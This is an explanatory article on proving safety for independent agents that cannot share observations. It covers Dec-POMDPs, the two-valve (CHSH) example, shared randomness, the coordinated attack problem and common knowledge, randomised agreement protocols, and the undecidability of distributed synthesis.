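# Guaranteeing safe joint behaviour when independent AI agents cannot share observations

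## The model and the meaning of a safety guarantee

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, such as robots, aircraft or software programs, that act in a shared environment. Each agent receives observations and chooses actions based on them. Often no agent sees the whole situation. A warehouse robot, for example, may have access to its own camera images but not those of a robot around the corner, and messages between them may be slow, impractical or impossible. But harm can depend on the combination of the agents' actions. Two robots that enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends collide, though either could have driven through safely alone. Researchers in distributed computing, control theory and artificial intelligence have asked when it is possible to prove in advance that such a group will avoid harm, and what the agents must have in common for the proof to hold.

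Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, observed that AI safety research has mostly concentrated on safeguarding individual systems. Checking each agent separately is not enough, because agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this for capabilities, showing that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The smallest case has three capabilities, and the third, forbidden one is available only to whoever holds the other two. If each agent holds one of those two, both pass an individual inspection, but together they can reach the third. A guarantee about joint behaviour therefore has to start from a model of the whole group.

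### From one agent to several

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; a conference paper from 2000, reposted in 2013) compares the standard models. The simplest is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a start state, a set of actions, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). The agent sees the state at every step, so its policy only needs to specify an action for each state and time.

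In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot observe the state directly. After each action it receives an observation o with probability O(o | a, s′), and its policy must choose actions based on the history of observations so far.

The decentralised version, the Dec-POMDP, has these components:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set of states S, with a start state;
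- a set of actions for each agent, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a1, …, an), which depend on what all the agents do;
- one reward R(s, a1, …, an), which all the agents share;
- a set of possible observations for each agent;
- observation probabilities O(o1, …, on | a1, …, an, s′), where agent i receives only its own part, oi.

A local policy maps one agent's own history to its actions, and a joint policy is one local policy for each agent. With n = 1, the model reduces to a POMDP. The word "decentralised" describes only how the agents act. A single planner with access to the full model may compute the whole joint policy beforehand, although provably no efficient general algorithm exists for this search. Once the agents are running, each has only its local policy and its own observations.

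What makes the one-agent case manageable is that the agent can throw its history away. It keeps a belief b, a probability for each state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation:

b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · Σs P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The new belief contains everything in the past that bears on the future. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) explains why such a belief is not enough when there are several agents. A robot at the mouth of the aisle may have an accurate belief about where the other robot is and still not know what to do, because the right action depends on what the other robot is about to do, which depends on what that robot has seen. So the first robot needs a belief about the second robot's belief. The second needs one about the first's, which includes the first's belief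 about the second's, and so on. Anantharam (2025), in *Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs*, called this a "thicket of beliefs" and knew of no broadly applicable way to handle it without restrictive assumptions about the dynamics.

Some work on multi-agent safety avoids the difficulties of separate observations by pooling them. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019), for instance, defines safety as keeping one joint belief inside a safe set, and its policy maps that belief to a joint action. This definition is reasonable for robots with a central controller that receives all their observations, but without one, no agent can compute the joint belief.

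### Violation probability

Let B be the set of bad states, those that the group must never enter, and let T be the length of the period that matters. The violation probability of a joint policy π is

V(π) = Pr(the state is in B at some time t ≤ T, when the agents follow π)

The words "at some time" matter because a system can be safe at one chosen moment without being safe at all times. Two robots that collide at noon and move apart by one o'clock are in a safe state at one o'clock. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019), which treats a single agent, distinguishes these two kinds of safety.

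A high expected reward does not guarantee a low V. Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* that a policy with the best expected payoff may still permit unlikely but very bad outcomes. They therefore maximised the expected payoff only among policies for which every possible outcome meets a threshold. The reward function can also encode the safety condition. If the reward is −1 on first entry to a bad state, where the process stops, and 0 everywhere else, the expected total reward is exactly −V(π). Finding the safest joint policy is then an ordinary Dec-POMDP problem.

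A safety guarantee is a proof, under stated assumptions, either that V(π) = 0 or that V(π) ≤ δ for some stated limit δ. *Distributed Synthesis in Continuous Time* (2016) makes a similar distinction for the problem of reaching a target, calling the demand for probability 1 "qualitative" and the general demand for probability at least p "quantitative". In a finite model over a finite period, V = 0 means that no possible sequence of events leads to a bad state, so the proof depends on which events are possible but not on their exact probabilities. A single possible event missing from the model, such as a sensor that sticks or a message that arrives twice, can invalidate this proof. A proof that V ≤ δ depends on the probabilities as well.

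A limit on risk must also be stated for a specific period. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds the risk in each interval between measurements and shows that, with a limit of d per interval, the chance of staying safe through all M intervals is at least (1 − d)^M. For d = 0.001 and M = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%. Keeping the total risk to 1% over the same run would require a limit of about one in 100,000 per interval.

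### Why safety has to come with progress

The easiest way to make V(π) zero is often to do nothing. Robots that never leave their charging stations never collide. Not every system has this option, since an aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. Policies that look sensible individually can also leave agents doing nothing. If two robots meet at a doorway and each waits until the other has gone through, they never collide, but neither gets through. This is deadlock, a situation in which no agent can make progress or no allowed action remains.

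A useful guarantee usually pairs safety with a goal. For one agent, *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (2018) sets two separate limits. The agent must reach a goal state with probability above 1 − δ1 and keep the probability of visiting unsafe states below δ2. *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning* (2023) uses a single number for a team, the probability of reaching a target set while avoiding a bad set. A single number is simpler to optimise but gives less information. A team with a 95% success probability might crash in the other 5% of runs, or it might stop safely before reaching the target. The two-limit form distinguishes these cases by limiting the probability of unsafe states separately.

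### The two-valve example

A very small problem is enough to show what separate observation costs. Two controllers work at opposite ends of a plant. Each has one alarm, which it alone can see, and one valve. The alarms are independent, and each is off (0) or on (1) with equal chance; call them x1 and x2. The controllers set their valves to a1 and a2, where 0 is closed and 1 is open. The plant stays safe if the valves are set differently when both alarms are on, and alike in the other three cases:

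a1 XOR a2 = x1 AND x2

XOR is 1 when its two inputs differ, and AND is 1 when both inputs are 1. Every other combination of valves is a bad state. Physicists know this problem as the CHSH game, which they use to distinguish classical from quantum behaviour.

A fixed local policy for controller 1 is a function f from its alarm to a valve setting, and for controller 2 a function g. To be safe in all four cases, the two functions would have to satisfy

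- f(0) XOR g(0) = 0
- f(0) XOR g(1) = 0
- f(1) XOR g(0) = 0
- f(1) XOR g(1) = 1

*The Mathematics of Entanglement* (2016) combines the four equations with XOR to show that no pair of functions satisfies them all. Each of f(0), f(1), g(0) and g(1) appears exactly twice on the left-hand sides, and anything XORed with itself is 0, so the left-hand sides combine to 0. The right-hand sides combine to 1, which is a contradiction.

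The same sum shows how many cases go wrong. Since the two totals always differ by 1, the number of broken constraints must be odd: one or three. Ambainis (2026), in *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game*, uses this fact and gives the best possible success rate as 3/4. Hence V(π) ≥ 25% for every pair of fixed policies. Of the 16 possible pairs, eight reach that figure, two for each case that can fail. The table shows one pair for each case; swapping "open" and "closed" for both controllers gives the other:

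| Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| always closed | always closed | both alarms on |
| always closed | open if its alarm is on | only alarm 2 on |
| open if its alarm is on | always closed | only alarm 1 on |
| open if its alarm is on | open if its alarm is off | both alarms off |

A single controller that saw both alarms would never fail, because it could keep valve 2 closed and open valve 1 exactly when both alarms are on. The two alarm bits together describe the situation completely. The 25% chance of failure arises only because each controller sees just one bit, and one reliable message from controller 2 to controller 1 would eliminate the risk.

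If fresh alarms arrive every hour, the chance of failure each hour is at least 1/4, whatever happened before. The chance of getting through T hours is therefore at most (3/4)^T, which is under 6% for ten hours. Controllers that see a whole batch of alarms before setting any valve can do slightly better by making their failures coincide. For two simultaneous copies of the game, Ambainis gives a best success rate of 10/16, compared with 9/16 for two separate plays. He also proved that the rate for n copies can never exceed about 0.809^n, so it still falls towards zero as the batch grows.

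### What a shared coin can do

The controllers might do better if they acted at random in a coordinated way. Suppose both receive the same list of coin tosses before the shift, and each may use them when choosing its valve setting. The tosses are independent of the alarms, so they give neither controller any information about what the other sees.

For each result c of the tosses, the controllers follow a fixed pair of policies πc. The overall violation probability is the weighted average of V(πc) over the possible results. Every V(πc) is at least 25%, so the average is too, and a shared coin cannot bring it below 25%. The same argument covers private coins, since they are a special case of shared coins in which each controller ignores the other's tosses.

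The point also holds beyond the valve example. Deshpande and Kulkarni (2022) proved in *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* that shared randomness never beats the best fixed local policies in any one-shot team problem with finitely many options. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, for Dec-POMDPs in general, the joint policies available with shared randomness are exactly the weighted averages of those available without it.

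A shared coin does not lower the risk under the original assumptions, but it has other uses, such as protecting against a wrong model. If both controllers always keep their valves closed, they fail whenever both alarms are on. If that happens 90% of the time instead of the expected 25%, V is 90%. If they use the coin to pick one of the four rows of the table at random, they fail with probability exactly 25% for every combination of alarms, so V stays at 25% however often each combination occurs.

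Limited memory is another case. In their paper on policy iteration, Bernstein and colleagues described two agents that each choose A or B in a world with two states. The agents cannot tell the states apart and remember nothing. If they choose by flipping independent fair coins, they lose R/2 per step on average, where R is the size of the reward at stake. If they share a coin and so choose alike, they average 0. But with one extra memory state each, they can alternate between A and B together and earn R at every step. The paper proves that for any controllers that use a shared coin, some larger set of controllers without one does at least as well.

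Identical agents raise a different difficulty. Two copies of one deterministic program do the same thing when they receive the same observations, so they fail when the task requires them to act differently. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, tested this on a game that rewards two agents only if they choose opposite actions. Learned policies without a way to break the symmetry stayed near a 50% success rate. Success reached 100% with a method in which each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, so that the numbers rank the agents. This method used communication as well as randomness. The averaging argument still holds, since it allows the best fixed policies to differ from one agent to another ("agent 1 takes the left, agent 2 the right"), but identical programs without names cannot carry out such a plan.

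The classical limit holds for ordinary robots and software. The one exception is controllers that share entangled particles, which can coordinate without sending a message in ways that no shared list of coin tosses allows. Their success rate in the two-valve problem rises to about 85.4%. Anantharam studied a different task, in which classical agents must keep failing at some minimum rate, and showed that agents given new, perfect entangled pairs at every step never fail.

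### Who chooses the policies

"The group is safe" can mean three quite different things, depending on who picks the local policies.

If one designer chooses every agent's policy, the guarantee is that a particular joint policy π has V(π) ≤ δ. This is the setting of most of the Dec-POMDP literature. In the two-valve example, the smallest achievable δ is 25%.

Separate designers may instead build their agents independently and follow a common rule. The rule allows each agent a range of local policies, and the guarantee has to cover every combination of allowed policies, including combinations that nobody has tried. Suppose the plant's rule requires only that each controller keep its valve in one position regardless of the alarm. One designer picks "closed" and the other picks "open". Both comply, but the plant fails in three cases out of four. Requiring both valves to stay closed brings the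 failure rate back to 25%, but leaves the designers no freedom.

The most demanding guarantee requires a local policy for agent 1 that keeps V ≤ δ whatever policies the other agents follow. In the two-valve example, for any deterministic policy of controller 1, controller 2 has a policy that makes three cases out of four fail. If controller 1 instead sets its valve by tossing a private coin, the valves match half the time whatever controller 2 does without knowing the result, so V is exactly 50%. Controller 1 cannot guarantee a lower figure, because controller 2 could also be tossing a coin. The best guarantee for this plant is therefore 25% with one designer and 50% against an arbitrary partner. Other systems have no useful guarantee of this kind. For example, a car that has stopped can still be hit from behind.

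### Five coordination assumptions

Each of these guarantees depends on a coordination assumption, which is something that the agents or their developers must have in common. These assumptions are of five kinds.

- A model. Somebody must know which states, actions and observations are possible, and for V ≤ δ how likely they are. In Anantharam's formulation both agents know the starting distribution and the transition probabilities. If one designer writes all the policies, it is enough that the designer's model fits the world; the agents only execute.
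- An agreed plan or rule. Several joint policies may be equally good, and mixing them can be disastrous. Take controller 1 from the first row of the table and controller 2 from the last. Each comes from a plan with a 25% failure rate, and together they fail 75% of the time.
- Compliance. Every agent must follow its part of the plan or rule, which excludes faults and sabotage as well as a designer who reads the rule differently.
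- A message channel. The two-valve problem has none. Where one exists, a guarantee has to say whether messages can be late, lost or altered.
- A clock. In a Dec-POMDP all the agents act at once, step by step. Even the shared list of coin tosses depends on this, because a controller that is one entry behind the other is reading a different coin.

The one-designer guarantee for the plant relies on the model, the plan and compliance, and over many rounds of coordinated coin tosses it also relies on the clock. The guarantee against an arbitrary partner needs neither the plan nor the partner's compliance. It assumes only a model of what the partner can do, in which the partner cannot see controller 1's private coin. If the partner sees the toss before setting its own valve, it can again make at least three cases out of four fail.

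## Unreliable messages and common knowledge, from 1978

One reliable message would make the two-valve plant safe. Real channels sometimes lose messages, and the possibility of loss alone can rule out a guarantee. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which the database researcher Jim Gray formalised in 1978. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, trace the problem to a 1975 paper on computer networks and describe it as the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

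Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above a valley, where the enemy waits. If both attack at the same time, they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no initial plan to attack, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, who normally needs an hour for the trip but may get lost in the dark or be captured. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a version in which the generals still cannot attack, even though every messenger happens to get through that night.

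The bad state here is an attack by one general alone. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, treats the generals as a team with identical payoffs: lowest if one attacks alone, higher if neither attacks, and highest if both do. The problem includes no probability that a messenger gets through, and a proof that V = 0 does not need one. Halpern explains the omission by noting that losses in real networks often come from congestion, which is extremely hard to predict.

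### Removing the last message

Suppose general A sends "attack at dawn" and the message arrives. A does not know whether it arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A cannot safely attack. B therefore sends an acknowledgement. B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A will not attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A again does not know whether its latest message arrived.

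Longer exchanges do not help. The proof removes the messages one at a time:

1. Suppose a protocol never leads to a lone attack, and that in some run both generals attack after d messages have arrived.
2. Consider the last message to arrive. Its sender receives nothing more before the attack, so everything looks the same to the sender whether or not this message gets through. (The recipient might respond to the silence by sending something new, but that can go astray too.)
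3. The sender therefore attacks even if the message disappears. Since the protocol never leads to a lone attack, the recipient must attack as well.
4. So there is also a run in which both attack after only d − 1 messages.
5. Repeating the argument leads to a run in which both attack although no message has arrived. But the generals had no plan, so without messages neither attacks. This is a contradiction.

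Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, proves a variant in which each general initially favours either attack or retreat. The generals must always make the same decision, and if they both favour the same action and every message arrives, they must take that action. The table shows the proof for the shortest protocol, in which the generals send each other one message at the same time.

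| Run | A favours | B favours | A's message | B's message | Who sees no change from the run above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | attack | arrives | arrives | |
| 2 | attack | attack | lost | arrives | A |
| 3 | attack | attack | lost | lost | B |
| 4 | retreat | attack | lost | lost | B |
| 5 | retreat | retreat | lost | lost | A |
| 6 | retreat | retreat | arrives | lost | A |
| 7 | retreat | retreat | arrives | arrives | B |

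A general who sees no change from the run above makes the same decision as in that run, and the other general must match it. The decision is therefore the same in all seven runs, but the rules require an attack in run 1 and a retreat in run 7. More messages would add runs to the table without removing this contradiction.

### What the generals would have to know

Halpern and Moses explained the result in terms of what the generals know about each other's knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members could deduce it by pooling everything they know. In the two-valve example, the controllers have distributed knowledge of whether both alarms are on, although a controller whose own alarm is on cannot tell alone. A stronger condition is that everyone knows the fact, and a still stronger one is that everyone knows that everyone knows it. The fact is common knowledge if this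 sequence continues without end.

The extra levels can matter in practice, as an old puzzle shows. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice does not know that Bob knows this, because if her own forehead were clean, he would see no mud. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is. Both say no. If Alice were clean, Bob would have said yes, so she concludes that she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes. They could not have worked this out without the announcement, even though each already knew that at least one of them was muddy. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

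Each trip the generals' messenger completes adds one level of knowledge, but no finite number of trips produces common knowledge. When A's message arrives, B knows that A wants to attack. When the acknowledgement arrives, A knows that B knows this.

Halpern and Moses proved that the generals need common knowledge. Each general's decision depends only on what that general has seen, so if A attacks after a certain history, A attacks in every run in which A has the same history. In a correct protocol, B is also attacking in all those runs, so A knows that both are attacking. The same holds for B. So whenever both attack, both know it. Because this is true in every run, both also know that both know it, and so on at every level.

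They also proved that messages cannot create this knowledge over an unreliable channel. Nothing becomes common knowledge there unless it would have done so with no messages at all. Together the two theorems show that under the following conditions neither general ever attacks:

- Each general follows a fixed protocol, in which actions depend only on that general's own history and clock.
- The protocol never permits a lone attack in any possible run.
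- If no message arrives, neither general attacks. This is the exact meaning of having no prior plan.
- At any moment, it is possible that no further message will ever arrive.
- A general who has received nothing for some time cannot rule out that the other has received nothing either.

*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) shows that for agents with finitely many internal states, some finite number of levels of knowledge is equivalent to common knowledge. The generals cannot reach even that finite number, so the infinite definition of common knowledge is not what makes it unattainable.

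### Safety without progress

If neither general ever attacks, V = 0 whatever happens to the messengers. The theorem rules out any protocol that has V = 0 and leads to a joint attack in even one possible run.

The condition about prior plans is essential because generals who had agreed the week before to attack on Tuesday at dawn, and had reliable clocks, could do so without sending a message. Halpern notes that the condition is there to exclude such trivial solutions. But over an unreliable channel, a prior agreement can guarantee joint action only if the action does not depend on what one side learns later. Suppose a scout tells A on Monday night that the enemy has doubled in strength. B has heard nothing and will attack at dawn, so A must attack too or leave B to fight alone. Sending a messenger to call off the attack does not solve the problem, because the proof also applies to a joint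 cancellation.

### Trading rounds for risk

The generals can make progress if they accept a small chance that one will attack alone. In the 1990s George Varghese and Nancy Lynch devised a randomised protocol for this. As Aspnes describes it, the generals exchange messages for r rounds, each time sending everything they know, including their levels.

- Before the first round, A draws a random whole number from 1 to r, called the key, and includes it in every message.
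- Each general has a level, which starts at 0. On learning that the other has reached level k, a general moves up to k + 1.
- After the last round, a general attacks if it knows the key, knows that both favour attack, and has a level at least as high as the key.

The two levels never differ by more than one, so a lone attack happens only if they differ and the key equals the higher one, which has probability 1/r.

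In a ten-round example where both generals favour attack, all messages arrive for the first six rounds, so both generals reach level 6. In round 7 only A's message arrives, which takes B to level 7, and no messages arrive after that. Both attack if the key is 6 or less (60% probability), B attacks alone if it is 7 (10%), and neither attacks if it is 8 or more (30%). If every message had arrived, both would have reached level 10 and attacked whatever the key.

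A coin helps here because the guarantee has to hold for every pattern of losses. It could not reduce the risk in the two-valve example, where the probabilities of the alarms were known. For any fixed key, some pattern of losses makes a lone attack certain, but if the key is random, a lone attack has a probability of at most 1/r under every pattern. This works only if the losses do not depend on the key. An enemy who could read the messages could let both generals climb to one level below the key, let one more message through and then block the rest, so that one general would attack alone.

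This protection requires many rounds. With 1,000 rounds, the limit on the risk is 0.1%. A system that takes 1,000 steps needs a limit of one in 100,000 at each step to keep its total risk near 1%, and that would take 100,000 rounds before every decision. At a millisecond per round this is 100 seconds, and at an hour per round it is more than 11 years.

Halpern and Moses point out that much less demanding methods exist if delivery probabilities are known. Suppose each messenger independently has a 10% chance of getting lost. A can send three with the same order and attack at dawn whether or not they arrive. B attacks if at least one arrives, so A attacks alone only 0.1% of the time. This figure holds only if the losses are independent. If one enemy patrol on the only road stops all three, A attacks alone.

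Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol could do much better in the worst case. The worst-case risk is at least 1/(r + 1) for any protocol in which both generals hold back if either favours retreat, and both attack if both favour attack and every message arrives. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised this lower bound to 1/r in June 2026, so the protocol is exactly optimal. For ten rounds, the bound rises from 9.1% to 10%.

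Their proof tracks A's probability of attacking as more messages get through. Let ε be the protocol's worst-case risk. For any pattern of losses, the two generals' probabilities of attacking can differ by at most ε, because a larger gap would push the risk of disagreement above ε. If A has heard nothing, A must never attack, because B might favour retreat. If A has received every message and both favour attack, A must always attack. These two situations are linked by a chain of runs in which each run looks the same as the next to one of the generals, alternating between the two. A's probability has to rise from 0 to 1 along this chain in r steps of at most ε each, so ε is at least 1/r.

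Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also proved that the levels in the protocol measure depth of knowledge. At level 1, a general knows what both generals favour; at level 2, it knows that both know this; and so on. The protocol replaces the unlimited depth of common knowledge with a finite depth chosen at random.

Better channels may allow much lower risks. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that if at least one message is certain to arrive in every round, the risk after r rounds is at least a constant times 3^−r, a bound that shrinks by a factor of 59,049 over ten rounds. They do not show that any protocol comes close to this bound, but it does not rule out a risk that falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

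### Which joint actions are out of reach

The impossibility depends on a lone attack by either general being disastrous. Suppose A's division could survive attacking alone but B's could not, so that only a lone attack by B would be disastrous. Then A can attack and send a message, and B can attack if the message arrives. B never attacks alone, and both attack whenever the messenger gets through.

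Many safety problems have this one-sided form. Two warehouse robots can share a narrow aisle if robot 1 enters only after receiving permission from robot 2, and robot 2, after giving permission, stays out until it hears that robot 1 has left. A lost message never causes a collision, but it can cause a long wait, or deadlock if robot 2 never hears that robot 1 has left.

If both kinds of lone action are bad, one might hope to make the task easier by giving up simultaneity. Halpern and Moses proved that this does not help when messages can disappear. Even a protocol that guarantees only that if one general attacks, the other will attack eventually is one in which neither ever attacks. Relaxing the timing does help when every message is sure to arrive. The table combines their results with those of Fagin and colleagues, for generals with no prior plan:

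| Delivery of messages | Attack at the same instant | Attack within a fixed time of each other | Both attack eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| May never arrive | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Always arrive, with no time limit | impossible | impossible | possible |
| Always arrive within a known time, but no shared clock | impossible | possible | possible |
| Always arrive within a known time, with a shared clock | possible | possible | possible |

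For the third row, suppose every message arrives within a millisecond, but the exact delay varies. A must wait a millisecond to be sure that B has the message. B does not know when A sent it, so B must wait another millisecond to be sure that A is sure, and each further level takes just as long. After a second they have a thousand levels, but they never reach common knowledge, because the delay is uncertain. If every message took exactly one millisecond, its contents would be common knowledge once that millisecond had passed. A shared clock also solves the problem. A writes the sending time in the message. One millisecond after that time, both know that the message has arrived, and both know that they know.

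A limit on the number of failures can also restore the guarantee. If the enemy can capture at most three messengers, A can send four, and at least one is sure to arrive. Halpern describes a similar result for agents that may crash. With reliable messages, a shared clock and at most t crashes, the surviving agents can all make the same decision at the same moment after t + 1 rounds of passing on everything they have heard. They need all t + 1 rounds even if nobody crashes, since no agent can be sure what the others have heard. If faulty agents may lie as well as crash, agreement is possible only when fewer than a third of the agents are faulty. Without a shared clock or any limit on delays, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one agent may crash, because the others cannot tell a crashed agent from a slow one.

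Real clocks never agree perfectly, and real delays always vary a little. Halpern and Moses proved that under these conditions no new fact can become common knowledge, even among people in the same room. Fagin and colleagues give two reasons why people and computers still coordinate all the time. Most tasks do not need perfect simultaneity, and a model that ignores tiny differences in timing is often good enough. They judge such a model by whether the system still meets its specification when the differences are put back. For example, if each of the muddy children takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what the others say, they still give the right answers, but no longer at exactly the same instant.

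The same test applies to safety proofs. In a Dec-POMDP all the agents act simultaneously, so a proof that V = 0 carries over to real machines only if they still avoid every bad state when some act slightly early or late. In a distributed database, for example, different sites record the same transaction at slightly different moments, and Halpern and Moses describe a "window of vulnerability" in which their records conflict. For two robots lifting a load together, the designer would have to show that the load stays level enough even if one robot starts after the other by the longest delay the system allows.

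## Constructing safe programs that see different inputs, from 1990

The valve and generals examples are small enough to analyse by hand. For a larger system, a designer would like an algorithm that takes a specification and either produces a program for each agent or reports that no suitable programs exist. Computer scientists call this task synthesis. It is more demanding than verification, which checks existing programs.

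The programs must meet the specification whatever inputs they receive, so researchers treat synthesis as an infinite game against the environment. At every step, the environment picks the inputs and the programs pick the outputs. Specifications are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines statements about single moments with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "in the next step". *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to Alonzo Church in 1957. In 1969, Büchi and Landweber solved it for one program that sees all the inputs, with an algorithm that decides which side can win.

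In 1990 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner considered several programs that each see only part of the input. They proved that the problem is undecidable for two programs that receive different inputs and cannot communicate, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every specification whether two such programs can satisfy it. Unlike the generals' problem, which provably has no solution, a given specification may well have one.

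### Encoding a computer in a specification

The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple model computers with an unlimited tape. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts. Pnueli and Rosner showed how to turn any machine M into a specification that two programs can meet if and only if M halts. A synthesis algorithm could therefore decide whether any given machine halts, so no such algorithm can exist.

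Finkbeiner and Schewe's *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (2005) gave a compact version of this argument. Each program waits for a start signal that only it can see, and must then print M's successive configurations C1, C2, C3 and so on, one symbol per step.

The difficulty is to check the printout. An LTL specification can keep track of only a fixed amount of information, and configurations can grow without limit, so it cannot store one configuration and compare it with the next. But it can compare two printouts that run side by side, because a single step of M changes only the symbols near the head. The specification therefore has two rules:

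- After its start signal, each program prints C1 and C2, and then further configurations.
- If one program prints a configuration while the other prints its successor, the next two configurations they print must be related in the same way.

Suppose the environment starts program 2 just as program 1 finishes C1:

| | First stretch | Second stretch | Third stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | C1 | C2 | must be C3 |
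| Program 2 | waits | C1 | C2 |

In the second stretch, program 1 prints the successor of what program 2 prints, so it must do the same in the third. Program 2 prints C2 there, so program 1 must print C3. Since program 1 cannot observe when program 2 started, it must print C3 at this point in every run, whether or not the comparison takes place. The same argument applies to program 2 with the roles swapped. If the delay between the start signals equals the length of C2, the comparison forces C4, and longer configurations force the rest of M's run, one configuration at a time.

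The last requirement is that both programs eventually print M's halting state. Two finite programs can do this by printing M's whole run if M halts, but no programs can do it if M never halts.

The argument depends on hiding each start signal from the other program. If program 1 could see both signals, it could print correct configurations when a comparison was due and incorrect ones at other times. The argument still holds if the programs can read each other's output. Finkbeiner and Schewe give each program a private key as an additional input and require it to XOR its symbols with the key before printing them. The other program can read the result but cannot decipher it.

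This trick works only because the specification determines what the programs write on the channel. Bollig and colleagues note that Gastin, Sznajder and Zeitoun later considered specifications that refer only to external inputs and outputs. The programs can then use their channels to share what they see, and synthesis is decidable for more systems.

### Forks and pipelines

Finkbeiner and Schewe also showed that LTL synthesis is decidable for an architecture if and only if the architecture contains no information fork. An architecture specifies which programs receive which inputs and messages. An information fork is a pair of programs, both still to be written, each of which receives information from the environment that the other cannot fully deduce. This information may come directly or through other programs. Checking an architecture for forks takes time proportional to the number of variables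 times the square of the number of programs.

*Bounded Synthesis*, by Schewe and Finkbeiner, uses the example of an arbiter, which is a simple fork. Two programs control access to one resource. Program 1 sees only the first user's requests and program 2 only the second's. They must never grant access at the same time, and every request must eventually receive a grant. This specification is easy to meet. Program 1 can grant access at every odd step and program 2 at every even step, with both ignoring the requests. Undecidability means only that no algorithm can handle every specification for this architecture.

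In a pipeline of three programs, only program 1 receives input from outside. It sends messages to program 2, which sends messages to program 3. Because all three programs are fixed before the run, program 1 can use the messages it has sent to compute everything that the other two will receive and do. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, 2015) explains that an algorithm can therefore first solve the problem as if program 1 chose every output. The algorithm then discards the solutions that program 2 could not carry out with the information it has, and then those that program 3 could not.

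The two-valve plant is a fork, because each alarm is hidden from one controller. Connecting alarm 2 to controller 1 as well would remove the fork. Controller 1 would then have all the information that controller 2 has, and the algorithm for pipelines would apply.

Fixing one of the programs also removes the fork. If the designer of controller 2 publishes a finished program, an algorithm can decide, for any specification, whether some program for controller 1 works with it. If none does, a different program for controller 2 might still have allowed a solution. Fixing one program can be enough in larger systems too. In a two-way ring of five programs that Finkbeiner and Schewe analyse, fixing either of the two that form the fork makes synthesis decidable.

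A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. For n programs, their algorithm takes n-fold exponential time, and Schewe and Finkbeiner cite Rosner's proof that short specifications can require programs of a size comparable to that running time. For three programs and a specification of size 4, the threefold exponential is 2^(2^(2^4)), which has 19,729 digits.

These results also assume that all the programs act in step, on a shared clock. Jacobs, Tentrup and Zimmermann (2017) point out in *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* that if the programs run at their own speeds, LTL synthesis is undecidable when there is more than one program to write.

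### Hierarchical information and identical programs

Pipelines, like other decidable cases, have hierarchical information, which means the agents can be ordered so that each can work out from its own history everything the agents after it have observed. The most informed agent can therefore calculate what the others believe. Peterson and Reif proved in 1979 that a closely related problem is decidable when such an order exists, and undecidable for two agents when it doesn't.

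Berwanger and colleagues showed that synthesis remains decidable if the order changes during the run. The order may even disappear for a while, provided that it always returns and that every agent can observe the facts on which success depends. For example, two robots could explore separately for a minute at a time and then meet, when robot 2 gives robot 1 its log of the past minute. Robot 1 knows everything that robot 2 knows at each meeting, though not in between. Two robots that rely on their own cameras and never share what they see have no such order.

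Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2017), in *Symmetric Synthesis*, proved that requiring all the agents to run the same program does not, in general, make synthesis easier. If every copy sees all the inputs, arranged from its own point of view, the problem is decidable in time exponential in the number of copies. If the copies see only some of the inputs, it becomes undecidable, even for some architectures where synthesis is decidable when the programs may differ. This is because two copies with the same history must act the same way, even in different runs, and the standard algorithms rely on finite automata, which cannot check this condition.

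### Never entering a bad state

Pnueli and Rosner's specification requires progress, because the programs must eventually print the halting state. A specification that only forbids bad states requires less. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments*, found that the difficulty of constructing programs to meet such a specification depends on how much of the past it refers to.

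If the rule applies to each moment separately, as in the two-valve plant, the problem is decidable for every architecture. Memory cannot help, because programs that are safe at the first step can repeat that behaviour at every later step. Checking the 16 pairs of fixed policies is therefore enough to determine whether any programs can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

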